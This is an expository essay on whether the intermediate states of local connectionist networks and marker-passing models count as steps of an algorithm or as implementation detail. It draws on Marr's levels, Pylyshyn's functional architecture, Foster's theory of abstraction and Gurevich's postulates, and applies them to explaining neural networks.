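# Algorithmic and implementational states in local connectionist networks and marker-passing models, and what they mean for explaining neural networks

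## Levels of explanation and two kinds of network model

Connectionist networks model thinking with many simple units that pass numbers to one another. In local connectionist networks, which flourished in the 1980s, the designer gives each unit a nameable meaning, such as a word, one sense of a word or a class of animals. Marker-passing models also represent concepts as a network, but they search it by sending discrete tags along the links. Both kinds of model go through a series of internal states to reach an answer. Some of these states may be algorithmic, meaning that they are steps in a method for solving the problem, as carrying a digit is a step in adding. Others may be implementational, meaning that they belong only to the way particular machinery carries out the method. It is often unclear whether a given state is algorithmic or implementational.

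*Toward Connectionist Parsing* (Small, Cottrell and Shastri, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "A man threw up a ball." The network has one unit, PROPEL, for "threw" in the sense of throwing, and another, VOMIT, for "threw up" in the sense of vomiting. After "a man threw", PROPEL is active and VOMIT is not, because VOMIT needs both "threw" and "up". When "up" arrives, VOMIT becomes more active than PROPEL, since "threw up" usually means vomiting. When "a ball" arrives, its unit supports the role of thing thrown and suppresses the role of thing vomited, and PROPEL ends up more active than VOMIT.

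So for a moment the wrong meaning was more active. Small and colleagues describe the network as passing through "(wrong) intermediate hypotheses", and Cottrell (1987) also treats word senses as competing hypotheses, each with its own node. This is how we talk about reasoning, when someone considers an idea and then drops it. But we could describe the same events without mentioning hypotheses, by saying that one number rose above another and later fell below it. Is VOMIT's lead a step in working out what the sentence means, or a by-product of how the network is implemented?

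People do something similar, and not always knowingly. Seidenberg and Tanenhaus (1980), in *Chronometric Studies of Lexical Ambiguity Resolution*, reviewed six experiments in which listeners heard a sentence and then read a single word aloud from a screen. In sentences like "John began to tire", where the grammar allows only one meaning, listeners were quicker to read words related to either meaning (sleep or wheels) if the word appeared at once. After a delay of 200 milliseconds, only words related to the fitting meaning kept the advantage. But in "The farmer removed the straw", where "farmer" points to one meaning of "straw", only that meaning showed any effect, even with no delay. On the traditional account of the two-meaning pattern, the listener is usually aware of one reading, and the other gets only "transient subconscious activation". The misreading's lead in VOMIT lasts longer, until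 the next phrase comes in, and a listener might well notice it. Anyone who holds that a reasoner must be able to report each step of its reasoning will therefore want to treat the two cases differently.

### Marr's three levels

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

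At the level of computational theory, one explains what the register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what people accept as a correct bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The explanation does not yet involve the inside of the machine.

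An explanation at the level of representation and algorithm describes how the addition is done, including how the numbers are written and what procedure is used on numbers written that way. Cash registers usually use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column passes 9. Other notations and procedures would produce the same totals, but the notation affects what is easy to do with the numbers. Powers of 2 are easy to recognize in binary and hard to recognize in decimal, while the reverse is true for powers of 10. Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward.

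The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm that the register's wires and transistors carry out. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction toy. It plays by a standard method that cannot lose.

In the cash register, "carry 1" is an algorithmic state, which the child and the machine both go through. The voltage that holds the carried digit is implementational, and the child has no such voltage. These states are easy to sort only because somebody designed the register to follow a procedure that everyone already knew. The network with PROPEL and VOMIT has no separate written procedure to compare its activations with.

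Marr's treatment of the Necker cube, an ambiguous figure, comes close to the puzzle about VOMIT. The cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations in depth. Marr grants that part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, yet few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two three-dimensional interpretations. (Afterimages are different, because their physical mechanism explains most of the effect.) By the same reasoning, an account of the "threw up" sentence purely in terms of rising and falling numbers omits the fact that the two stable patterns stand for two readings. This is a good argument for giving the end states a meaning, but it doesn't show that every state the network passes through on the way to them is a step in an algorithm.

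The number of levels is also in some doubt. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with a separate level between algorithm and hardware for committing the algorithm to particular mechanisms. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that the three levels are better seen as three kinds of question, which one can ask repeatedly about the same system. For example, a Lisp program may contain the instruction to take the first item on a list. How the computer finds that item is a matter of implementation to the Lisp programmer, but it is an algorithm with steps of its own to the person who wrote the machine code that finds it. McClamrock concludes that how many such layers a given system has is an empirical matter, and that the answer could be none or many.

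It therefore makes little sense to ask about VOMIT's status without naming an algorithm, because a state can be implementational relative to one algorithm and algorithmic relative to a more detailed one underneath. A single unit also doesn't count as implementation just because it is a small part of the network. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis for Explaining Information-Processing*, stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not the levels one gets by taking a thing apart into smaller and smaller pieces.

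### Units, weights and settling

A unit is a very simple calculating element. It holds one number, its activation, and it passes that number on to other units through connections. Each connection has a weight. A positive weight makes the connection excitatory, so that more activation in the sending unit tends to raise the receiving one; a negative weight makes it inhibitory. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the usual formula for the total input $x_j$ that reaches unit $j$:

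$$x_j = -\theta_j + \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the threshold of unit $j$, the amount of support it needs before its total input $x_j$ turns positive. An update rule turns the total input into a new activation. The simplest rule sets the activation to 1 if $x_j$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Another very common rule is the logistic function, $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Connectionist systems for natural language understanding* (Selman, 1989) describes a version in which the new activation also depends on the old one and all units update in parallel.

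Suppose "threw" and "up" each connect to VOMIT with weight 1, and VOMIT's threshold is 1.5. With only "threw" active, the total input is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and under the simple rule VOMIT stays at 0. With both words active, it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and VOMIT goes to 1. (The logistic function would give about 0.38 and 0.62.) The unit therefore computes "and". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that neuron-like units could compute "and", "or" and "not". Under the simple rule, moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4 would not change when VOMIT comes on. Moving it to 0.5 would turn "and" into "or", because "threw" alone would then activate VOMIT. So some differences in the numbers change what the unit contributes and others don't, which hints that a coarser description than the list of activations might be the right one.

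In most of these models the units excite and inhibit one another in loops, so the network has to update repeatedly until the activations stop changing, which is called settling. *Phenomenologically Plausible Parsing* (Waltz and Pollack, 1984) describes a sentence-reading network that starts out ambiguous and unstable and then settles on one interpretation. Hinton presents settling as a search. Each unit stands for a piece of a possible solution, each weight encodes how well two pieces go together, and the stable state is one in which the pieces fit each other and the input. The connections and their weights store the network's long-term knowledge, while the activations hold only its current state.

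A network is not guaranteed to settle. Hinton cites John Hopfield's result for networks whose weights are the same in both directions and whose units update one at a time. The updates never raise a quantity called the energy, and the network eventually reaches a local minimum. One could therefore describe the whole process as a ball rolling into a valley, without mentioning hypotheses.

In Selman's retelling of the "threw up" example, the network settles after "up", with VOMIT most active, and settles again after "a ball". The state in which VOMIT leads is therefore stable and the best fit to the words so far, unlike the dozens of intermediate values the units may take while settling. A description with one entry per word (PROPEL, then VOMIT, then PROPEL) would keep VOMIT's lead and omit the intermediate values. If anything here should be called a step, the state at the end of each settling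 is a better candidate than an update along the way.

The two sense units also inhibit each other, so the more active one tends to suppress the other. Bechtel and Shagrir discuss the same arrangement in gene regulatory networks, where two components that suppress each other can form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has dropped well below that level. They assign such patterns of organisation to the algorithmic level because a pattern has the same effect whatever its parts are made of. That favours treating the mutual inhibition between PROPEL and VOMIT as algorithmic. But a gene switch with the same organisation doesn't weigh two readings of a sentence, so the organisation can't be enough by itself. What the units stand for must matter too, as the word "representation" in the name of Marr's middle level suggests.

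### Local and distributed representation

PROPEL and VOMIT are local representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local scheme as using one computing element for each entity. A distributed scheme represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns for many entities.

In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed network, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, so changing the weights for chimpanzees also makes the network somewhat more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. In a local network, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections leaves the gorilla unit as it was, and the designer has to add another process to carry the fact over. However, local units make it simple to represent two possibilities at once. The units for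 PROPEL and VOMIT can both be partly active, and it is easy to see which is more active. Two patterns over the same units tend to interfere with each other, so a distributed network may have no state that clearly corresponds to both senses being active with the wrong one stronger.

The distinction between local and distributed networks is not sharp. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both extremes as accounts of the brain and preferred a compact code derived from the idea of one neuron per concept. Hendler, in *Spreading Activation over Distributed Microfeatures*, passed activation over weights produced by a distributed learning procedure and got simple inferences like those familiar from networks with "semantically nameable nodes". Hinton points out that "local" and "distributed" refer to a relation between a network and the language used to describe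 it. VOMIT is local relative to a list of English word senses. For any network, one could invent a vocabulary with a term for whatever each unit responds to, and the network would be local relative to that vocabulary.

The people who built distributed models did not give one steady answer about whether those models state algorithms, as local networks may seem to, or only implement them. The psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that distributed models of memory belonged to the implementational level and that psychological evidence therefore had no bearing on them. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that their model specified how a system represents, stores and retrieves information, which is Marr's algorithmic level, and that it competed there with other psychological theories. Two models might be able to compute the same things and still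 differ in how they do it. They compared this to sorting programs, which all return the same sorted list, though the time one takes may grow enormously faster with the length of the list than the time another takes. A year later, however, they and Hinton wrote that it was wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to schemes such as semantic networks, and more fruitful to treat them as one way of implementing those schemes, though a way with unexpected properties of its own.

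### Semantic networks and markers

A semantic network is a diagram of knowledge in which the nodes are concepts and the links are relations between them. For example, a link from "chimpanzee" to "ape" might mean "is a kind of", and one from "chimpanzee" to "onion" might mean "likes". Two common ways to search such a network are spreading activation and marker passing. In spreading activation, a starting node gets a number, and portions of it flow along the links, usually weakening as they go, so nearby concepts end up more active than remote ones. In marker passing, which Selman calls the discrete form of spreading activation, the program sends out tags that are either at a node or not, and tags from different starting points can stay distinct. When a tag from "chimpanzee" and a tag from "soup" both reach "onion", the program registers the meeting and can use the path between the two concepts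 as a possible connection. An activation of 0.4 at "onion" doesn't show whether it came from "chimpanzee", "soup" or both. Markers therefore look much more like written steps in a calculation than activations do, though a marker can be easy to read without being a step in the algorithm.

### What a label explains

Whether these states are algorithmic or implementational determines how much a unit's name explains. Suppose VOMIT's lead is a step in a method that uses the usual meaning of a phrase until a later word counts against it. Then the name helps explain what the network does. Someone who knows the method can predict, without looking at the weights, that VOMIT would have stayed in front if "dinner" had replaced "a ball", and can expect the same of any other system that follows the method. If the lead is only part of the implementation, the name just labels a part of the network. An explanation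 of what the network does would then have to refer to the weights and the update rule, and another network might arrive at all the same readings without passing through any such state.

Having chosen the names oneself is little help in telling these cases apart. Hinton and colleagues observe that people who put in all the connections by hand easily feel that they understand the network, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" when the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. In trained networks, researchers name units or patterns only after training, and they can record and alter any activation as they do so. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) applies the old questions about computation to these networks. It bases its account of implementation on causal relations between coarser and finer descriptions of a system, and argues that generalisation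 and prediction are the best places to look for answers. Carol Foster's thesis, *Algorithms, abstraction and implementation*, frames the underlying question as whether two models go through the same states at some level of description, which can be answered only with an exact definition of an algorithm in terms of its states.

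## What makes a state a step of an algorithm

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same states, at some level of description, on the way to the output. Insertion sort and merge sort are weakly equivalent, but few people would say that they follow the same algorithm. Insertion sort inserts each number in turn into its place among those already sorted, while merge sort sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones. Insertion sort needs three comparisons to sort 1, 2, 3, 4 and six to sort 4, 3, 2, 1, while merge sort needs four in both cases.

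It is hard to define "the same states". A computer's circuits go through many electrical states during a single comparison, and a different kind of computer running the same program may share none of them. Hardly any two systems would be strongly equivalent if all these states counted, but strong equivalence would be the same as weak equivalence if only the input and output did.

### Basic operations

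In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) defines a system's functional architecture as its basic resources, including the operations it can perform without building them out of simpler ones. An algorithm runs directly on an architecture if each elementary step of the algorithm matches an operation the architecture already has. If a programmer first has to build the steps out of other operations, the programmer is emulating a second architecture on the first, and only the second runs the algorithm directly.

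One of Pylyshyn's examples is hash coding, in which a program computes an address from a word and looks the word up at that address. If the machine can fetch the contents of any address in one operation, a lookup takes about the same number of steps however many words the table holds. A Turing machine has to move along a tape to reach a symbol, so the number of steps grows as the square of the number of entries. The Turing machine still finds the right entry, but it loses the nearly constant lookup time that makes hash coding worth using.

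On this view, the algorithm includes every state that represents something and helps to explain the behaviour, and there must be no other representational states between consecutive states of the algorithm. Anything that happens inside a basic operation is implementational. In the "threw up" network, if "settle on the best-fitting sense" is a basic operation, the algorithm has one state per word or phrase, and the units' values during settling are implementational. If the basic operation is a single update, every set of activations is a step.

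A theorist can't choose basic operations just because they suit the theory. Pylyshyn warns that explanations become trivial if "find the winning move" can be a basic operation, and the same goes for "pick the right sense" in an account of how people understand sentences. According to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Pylyshyn quotes, a description of how people solve problems misses the problem solving if its operations are so large that the solving happens inside them. But if the operations are too small, the choice of the next one looks arbitrary, because it depends on a plan that the description leaves out.

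There are several ways to find out that a supposedly basic operation has steps inside it. People can sometimes say what they are thinking while they work, though they miss some states and make up others. Mistakes can also be informative. Children learning subtraction make errors that look random, but Brown and Burton's BUGGY model accounts for them systematically with a large number of detailed rules and sub-procedures. Pylyshyn also counts it as evidence of further steps if some other process can make use of a state. In Seidenberg and Tanenhaus's experiments, hearing "John began to tire" briefly made people quicker to read words related to wheels. It seems that the process of reading a word could use the unsuitable meaning, which would make that meaning's activation an intermediate step in understanding the sentence. (One could reply that the speed-up happens within a single mental dictionary,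 so that no separate process is involved.)

### What timing can show

Pylyshyn argues that behaviour can help establish more than weak equivalence, because not all behaviour plays the same part in testing a theory. He is answering a common objection that psychologists can never establish more than this because they have only behaviour to go on. In a memory experiment, the model should output the subject's answers, but it shouldn't also output the time each answer takes. A program that printed the right answer followed by the right number of milliseconds would fit the data without having worked out the answer as a person does. The time is useful because it may indicate how much processing the answer required.

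This leads to a test that Pylyshyn calls complexity equivalence. Two programs pass if the time or other resources they need vary in the same way from one input to another. Their total times can differ, since the same algorithm can run on a faster machine. Two programs can also pass if one uses a single operation where the other uses a fixed chain of them, because the chain adds the same amount to every run. They fail if the single operation replaces a loop that repeats more often for some inputs than for others. Insertion sort and merge sort fail the test, since the order of the list makes a large difference to how long insertion sort takes and little difference to merge sort.

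Settling is a loop, and the number of updates it takes generally depends on the input. If each update is an operation, "settle" can't be a basic operation, and the description PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL leaves out real steps. A network may settle slowly because two readings fit the sentence almost equally well, and the delay then reflects the problem the network is solving. Someone who prefers the three-step description might answer that settling time is a feature of the machinery, like the time a disk's moving arm takes to reach the data, which Pylyshyn allows for. But the comparison is a poor one in such cases, because the arm's delay has nothing to do with what the data mean.

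Complexity equivalence is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient, because different algorithms could have the same pattern of resource use. It may also be too strict, since two programs that search a list from opposite ends fail the test, though many theorists would say they use the same algorithm. Timing data from people can also mislead. Subjects who scan across a mental picture may take longer over longer distances only because they are reproducing the time they think real scanning would take.

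### Beliefs and the fixed architecture

Pylyshyn's other test is whether a person's beliefs or goals can change a process in a way that makes sense given what they are about. For example, people might imagine an object moving more slowly if they believe it is heavy. Pylyshyn calls such a process cognitively penetrable and concludes that it can't be a basic operation, because any explanation of it has to include beliefs and inferences. The architecture is supposed to help explain how new beliefs change behaviour, and it couldn't do so if it changed with them in the same rational way.

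Critics pointed out that beliefs influence many things that are not cognitive. Fear makes the heart beat faster, and people can learn to control their heart rate through biofeedback. Georges Rey added that people have learned to tamper with almost everything, including the reproductive cycle of chickens. Pylyshyn answered that these are influences of the wrong kind. Believing that one is in danger raises the heart rate, but the new rate doesn't follow from the belief the way a conclusion follows from a premise. Telling the two kinds of influence apart takes judgement, as does any experiment in which the subjects have to understand instructions.

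In the "threw up" network, the activations depend on the sentence but the update rule doesn't, so the test suggests that the rule is part of the architecture and the activations are what it operates on. The human evidence is less clear. When listeners hear "John began to tire", the wheels meaning has an effect at first, so their knowledge of grammar doesn't penetrate the earliest stage. This suggests that one basic operation retrieves all the meanings of a word and a later one selects among them. The state in which both meanings are active would then be a step between the two, even though the listener is usually unaware of it. In "The farmer removed the straw", however, only one meaning had any effect, even at the start. Retrieval could still be basic if this happens merely because "farmer" and "straw" are associated, but not if listeners infer what a farmer would remove, because retrieval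 would then be penetrable.

Pylyshyn admits that the two tests might not pick out the same architecture. The architecture can also change with practice, which may turn a slow series of operations into a single fast one. A state that is a step of the algorithm in a beginner could therefore be absent, or merely implementational, in an expert. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* treats architecture as a separate level from algorithm and implementation.

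### Algorithms as sets of sequences

Carol Foster's theory has no privileged set of basic operations. In *emergence and rigour*, a message to an online discussion group, Foster (1990) defines an algorithm as a set of sequences of states. Each state is a set of label-value pairs, such as {PROPEL: 0.8, VOMIT: 0.1}, which are measurements of a real or hypothetical system. Each sequence is one path the system can take, and the set contains the paths for all possible inputs at a particular level of description.

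One algorithm is an abstraction of another if certain operations lead from the more detailed one to the less detailed one. The more detailed one is then an implementation of the other. Foster gives three examples of permitted operations:

- combining two label-value pairs into one;
- combining two adjacent states into one;
- applying the same function to all the values of a given label, throughout the algorithm.

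Given two algorithms, one can then prove whether either is an abstraction of the other. Sometimes each is an abstraction of the other, as when two descriptions of a network differ only in whether activations run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

Foster illustrates abstraction with a group of electrical generators. Each one, running alone, strays by up to 10% from an average frequency. When engineers connect them in a suitable network, those running ahead compensate for those falling behind, and the group behaves like a single, more reliable generator. Here are Foster's figures for four generators at four successive moments, as percentages above or below the average, with the combined values in the last row:

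| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | +9 | +8 | +4.5 | +8 |
| g2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| g3 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −5 |
| g4 | −8 | −6 | +1 | +1 |
| g | +2 | +0.5 | +4.5 | +1 |

The last row is obtained by combining the four pairs at each moment into a single pair whose value is a list of four numbers, then applying the same function, addition, to every list. At the first moment this gives 9 + 3 − 2 − 8 = 2. The "virtual" generator g never deviates by more than 4.5%, although g1 deviates by as much as 9%. These figures only illustrate the theory. Dividing each total by four to get the average deviation (0.5%, 0.125%, 1.125% and 0.25%) would also be a valid abstraction. Neither adding nor averaging can be reversed, because many other combinations, such as +2, 0, 0 and 0, also add up to 2.

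The same operations work on the "threw up" network. The activations in this table are invented:

| | PROPEL | VOMIT | More active |
|---|---|---|---|
| "threw", settled | 0.8 | 0.1 | PROPEL |
| "up", first update | 0.7 | 0.4 | PROPEL |
| "up", second update | 0.5 | 0.6 | VOMIT |
| "up", settled | 0.3 | 0.8 | VOMIT |
| "a ball", first update | 0.5 | 0.6 | VOMIT |
| "a ball", settled | 0.8 | 0.2 | PROPEL |

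If we combine the two activations by recording only which is larger, we get the last column. If we then combine adjacent states that have the same value, we get PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL. VOMIT's lead is a state of this short algorithm, while the difference between activations of 0.6 and 0.8 is part of its implementation. In the longer algorithm that lists the activations, that difference is algorithmic too.

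*Algorithms, abstraction and implementation* separates this kind of abstraction, which removes detail, from abstraction away from concrete things. It has three levels of concreteness but many algorithmic levels, each with its own amount of detail. Pylyshyn also accepts that behaviour has many useful descriptions, but insists on one basic level to connect them to a mechanism. Without that level, a theorist could settle for whichever description is convenient. Foster's theory guards against this differently, by requiring a proof that a more detailed algorithm implements the convenient one.

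The theory is useful for comparing very different models. Foster began with the problem of characterising classical and connectionist "algorithms". Corbí (1993) describes how different these are. The basic states of a classical model are formulae made of symbols, and those of a connectionist model are patterns of activation and connection. Both can be written as label-value pairs, and two models are comparable if they have a common abstraction. A distributed network might have no unit for either sense of "threw up", but some function of its activity might still give the sequence PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL. Marker-passing states can also be written as label-value pairs. One could contain "chimpanzee tag at onion: yes" and "soup tag at onion: yes". If we combine these into "tags at onion: 2", we no longer know where the tags came from, just as we can't tell from an activation where it came from.

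One can also get from a low-level description to a high-level one by considering more of the context. McClamrock points out that discussions of levels tend to confuse this with removing detail. A processor might perform exactly the same operation, storing a number at an address, at two places in a program. In one place this sets the carry digit in a sum, and in the other it adds a letter to a line of text. One has to look at the rest of the program to describe the first operation as "carry" rather than "store", because removing detail from the operation itself won't show its role in the sum.

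A label like VOMIT doesn't establish what the number paired with it represents, though it may seem to. Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* defines an "observable" as a variable together with the set of values it can take and a statement of the feature it represents. Two people who record heights, one in feet and the other in metres, may use the same variable with the same possible values, but they have different observables. By that standard, {VOMIT: 0.8} doesn't yet describe someone favouring a reading. We also need a reason for saying that the number represents a reading, and that reason will come from how the unit is connected to words and to other senses.

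### A rule for getting to the next state

Foster's definition tells us which sequences a system can go through, but it doesn't require a rule that produces each state from the one before. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich proposed three postulates that do. Falkovich (2014), in *On Generic Computational Models*, restates them, slightly modified, for ordinary step-by-step algorithms:

- An algorithm has a set of states, including some initial states, and a function that leads from a state to the next one. A state with no next state is final.
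- A state consists of objects and the functions and relations that hold among them, described in a finite vocabulary. What the objects are made of is irrelevant. If two states have the same structure, the algorithm treats them in the same way.
- A fixed, finite set of expressions determines what changes at each step. If these expressions have the same values in two states, the algorithm makes the same changes to both.

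Falkovich gives a short sorting program as an example. Given the list 1, 0, it compares the two numbers, finds that the first is larger and exchanges them, all in one step. A programmer using an ordinary language would often make the exchange through a temporary variable, by saving the 1 there, copying the 0 into the first place and then copying the 1 into the second. Just before the last copy, the list would be 0, 0. Falkovich's algorithm has no such state, so the state is implementational relative to that algorithm, but it is a step of the more detailed algorithm that uses the temporary variable.

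The second postulate also reconciles Marr's view of numerals with Falkovich's. In his cash register example, Marr treated the choice between decimal and Roman numerals as part of the algorithm, whereas Falkovich holds that it makes no difference to the sorting program whether its index numbers are decimal or binary. A program that adds whole numbers in one step doesn't depend on how they are written, but one that adds column by column has the digits among its objects, so its decimal and binary versions are different algorithms.

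A small connectionist network can satisfy all three postulates. Its state contains the activations and weights, a fixed rule produces the next activations, and the rule has to calculate the total input of only finitely many units. The activations may be real numbers, since Falkovich counts idealised procedures on real numbers as algorithms. So every update of the "threw up" network can be a step of an algorithm, including those we might have wanted to dismiss as mere settling.

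Some networks don't qualify as algorithms as they stand, because the postulates exclude systems that change continuously, like a bouncing ball, and results that depend on the limit of an infinite series of steps. Units with a smooth update rule often approach their final values without ever reaching them, so the fully settled state may never occur in the sequence. In practice a modeller stops the network once the changes are small enough, and that stopping rule becomes part of the algorithm. The postulates also need an extension to cover networks that pick units to update at random.

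### Does a description have to be self-contained?

Gurevich's postulates require a state to contain everything that the algorithm needs to determine the next step. Falkovich is explicit that earlier history is unavailable unless the current state stores it. We can make a similar demand of any coarser description of a network. Let $f(s,x)$ be the detailed state that follows detailed state $s$ when input $x$ arrives, and let $h$ be the function that turns detailed states into coarse ones. The coarse description is self-contained if there is a rule $g$ such that, for every state the system can reach and every input,

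$$h(f(s,x)) = g(h(s),x)$$

The left side is the result of running the detailed system and then removing the detail. The right side is the result of removing the detail first and then applying the coarse rule. If the two sides are always equal, we can predict the coarse states without looking at the finer ones.

Suppose the deviations of Foster's four generators all halve from each moment to the next. Their total then halves too, and the description in terms of g is self-contained. Now suppose only g1's deviation halves and the others stay the same. A total of 2 then falls to 1 if the deviations start at +2, 0, 0 and 0, but stays at 2 if they start at 0, +2, 0 and 0, so the total doesn't determine what comes next. Addition is one of the functions Foster uses to make abstractions, however the generators behave, so an abstraction can be valid in Foster's sense without being self-contained.

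The short description of the "threw up" network could fail for a similar reason. Suppose a story about a sick man before the sentence raises VOMIT to 0.95 after "up", leaving PROPEL at 0.05. "A ball" might then be too weak to put PROPEL ahead, though it can when VOMIT is at 0.8 and PROPEL at 0.3. The two cases would have the same coarse state, VOMIT, and the same input, "a ball", but different next states. We could try to repair the description by adding the size of VOMIT's lead to the state.

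The main argument for requiring self-containment is that a step of an algorithm, unlike a mere label, should let us predict what happens next without checking the activations again. The requirement also makes it harder to hide the difficult part of a task in an unexplained transition.

However, a description can leave things out and still be accurate and useful. Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in, not which row. A rook that moves along its column appears to stay still, captures seem to happen at random, and the game looks almost lawless, although chess has strict rules. Yet one can follow every move in this form, and combining this description with that of a second observer who sees only the rows recovers the whole game. Similarly, a psychologist who models only one part of the mind may have a correct description that others can complete.

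Strict self-containment would also exclude algorithms that use chance, and hardly any physical machine would satisfy it all the time. Pylyshyn notes that components fail and memory runs out, events the program doesn't cover. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises a similar problem for brains, because physical limits on precision restrict how closely neurons can implement an algorithm.

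A weaker condition avoids most of these problems. When the system is running normally, the current state and the input should determine the next state, or at least the probability of each possible next state. Column-only chess would still fail, because the chance of a capture depends on the hidden rows. That seems right, since column-only chess truly describes a game but no one could use it as a set of rules for playing. Sometimes a state that fails this condition needs a higher-level goal rather than more detail. In Newell and Simon's example of operations that are too small, each choice looks capricious because the description omits a plan.

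### When algorithmic states are too easy to find

Even with this condition, a definition that mentions only states is too permissive. Foster's short list of operations does not rule out a function that turns every value into 0, and the result is self-contained, since 0 always leads to 0. If we accept it, any two systems have a common abstraction and are strongly equivalent at some level. We can avoid this case by requiring the coarse description to preserve the system's outputs.

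A more serious case is a device that only records the words it hears, so its state is the record of the words so far. We label each record with the state that the parsing algorithm would be in at that point. We label "a man threw" PROPEL, "a man threw up" VOMIT, and "a man threw up a ball" PROPEL again. The recorder then goes through exactly the same labelled states as the algorithm, but we did all the parsing when we chose the labels. If the algorithm is self-contained, so is this description of the recorder, because the label and the next word always fix the next label.

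The recorder doesn't give a reading of the sentence, so we might exclude it because its outputs are wrong. Someone could then attach a table that lists the correct reading of each complete sentence. Gurevich's third postulate rules out an infinite table, but a finite one would be enough for a test with a thousand sentences. The device would pass the test and go through a state labelled VOMIT on the way, without comparing one sense with another.

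Timing might expose the recorder, which would be no slower on ambiguous sentences, but only if the system we are comparing it with does slow down. We could also allow only simple functions from detailed states to labels. Checking which of two activations is larger is simpler than using a list of a thousand records, though it is hard to say where to draw the line. The problem with the recorder may be that we cannot change the state a label names without altering the record of the sentence, rather than that the function is complex. Someone could lower VOMIT's activation in the network after "up" and see whether this changed the reading, but in the recorder the label VOMIT is just our name for the words "a man threw up", so there is no separate activation to lower.

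## Implementing an algorithm, approximating one, or being a rival to it

Suppose the "threw up" network passes the test that the recorder failed, so that lowering VOMIT's activation changes the reading. We still wouldn't know how the network relates to the word-by-word description PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL.

The network may implement the word-by-word algorithm, in which case the algorithm is a self-contained description of the network, at least while the network runs normally. (Foster uses "implement" less strictly and doesn't require a self-contained rule.) The network may instead only approximate the algorithm. Then the algorithm's rule for getting to the next state usually holds, but it fails in cases we can predict only from the activations, as it did after the story about the sick man. Or the network may be a rival to the algorithm and reach the same readings by different steps, as merge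 sort and insertion sort reach the same list.

VOMIT's lead explains different things depending on whether the network implements the algorithm, approximates it, or is a rival to it. If the network implements the algorithm, the lead is one of the algorithm's states. If the network approximates the algorithm, the exact procedure is in the activations, and "VOMIT leads" is a convenient summary of them. If the network is a rival, we have to look for its steps elsewhere, perhaps in a comparison of whole interpretations instead of word-by-word choices.

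### The missing compiler

Broadbent's *A question of levels* (1985) treats distributed memory as an implementation, partly on the ground that a system with localised storage can compute anything a distributed one can. That would establish only weak equivalence, which is why Rumelhart and McClelland brought up sorting programs in their reply.

Broadbent also defended Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector, a logogen, that collects evidence for it. People recognise a word more quickly if they have met it recently, but the benefit depends on whether it reappears in the same form, such as print or speech. Supporters had accounted for this by giving each word several logogens. Broadbent suggested that one might be enough if the first encounter leaves effects along the whole pathway that processes the word. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that their own model predicts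 such effects for almost any change in the word or its context, with no extra units. They granted that some local models could fit the same data, but denied that this would make either model an implementation of the other. They are right, because showing that one model implements another requires a function from the states of one to the states of the other, and shared predictions don't supply it.

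Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues had a better version of the objection. They suggested that the logogen model might be like a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the distributed model like the assembly code into which a compiler translates it. Both would be algorithms, but the Pascal would be shorter and equivalent, so there would be no reason to write out the assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland answer that the two are sure to match only if a compiler produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Most programs one could write directly in assembly code are not translations of any Pascal program. Nobody compiled human memory from a psychological theory, so there may be no high-level description that fits it exactly.

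This argument shows that a system isn't guaranteed to have an exact high-level description. It doesn't show that such descriptions are rare among useful systems, and it has less force against networks designed by hand. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, mention Ballard's network for proving theorems, in which a mechanical procedure derives the wiring from a set of labels. This is effectively a compiler, so we can expect the network to follow the logical procedure it came from. The designers of the "threw up" network chose connections to suit the meanings of the units, but they didn't translate a word-by-word program into weights. So even though every unit has a clear label, we still have to find out whether such a program fits the network exactly.

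Rumelhart and McClelland prefer a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory make the same predictions over a wide range, and Newton's theory is often much easier to use because it treats objects as wholes. Where Newton's theory fails, physicists need quantum field theory, which also explains why Newton's works so well elsewhere. On this view, logogens are approximate descriptions of something that emerges from many small interactions. Users of the logogen model must decide whether a word has one logogen or three. A distributed model can allow "the functional equivalent of half a logogen", because the corresponding pattern needn't be a separate thing.

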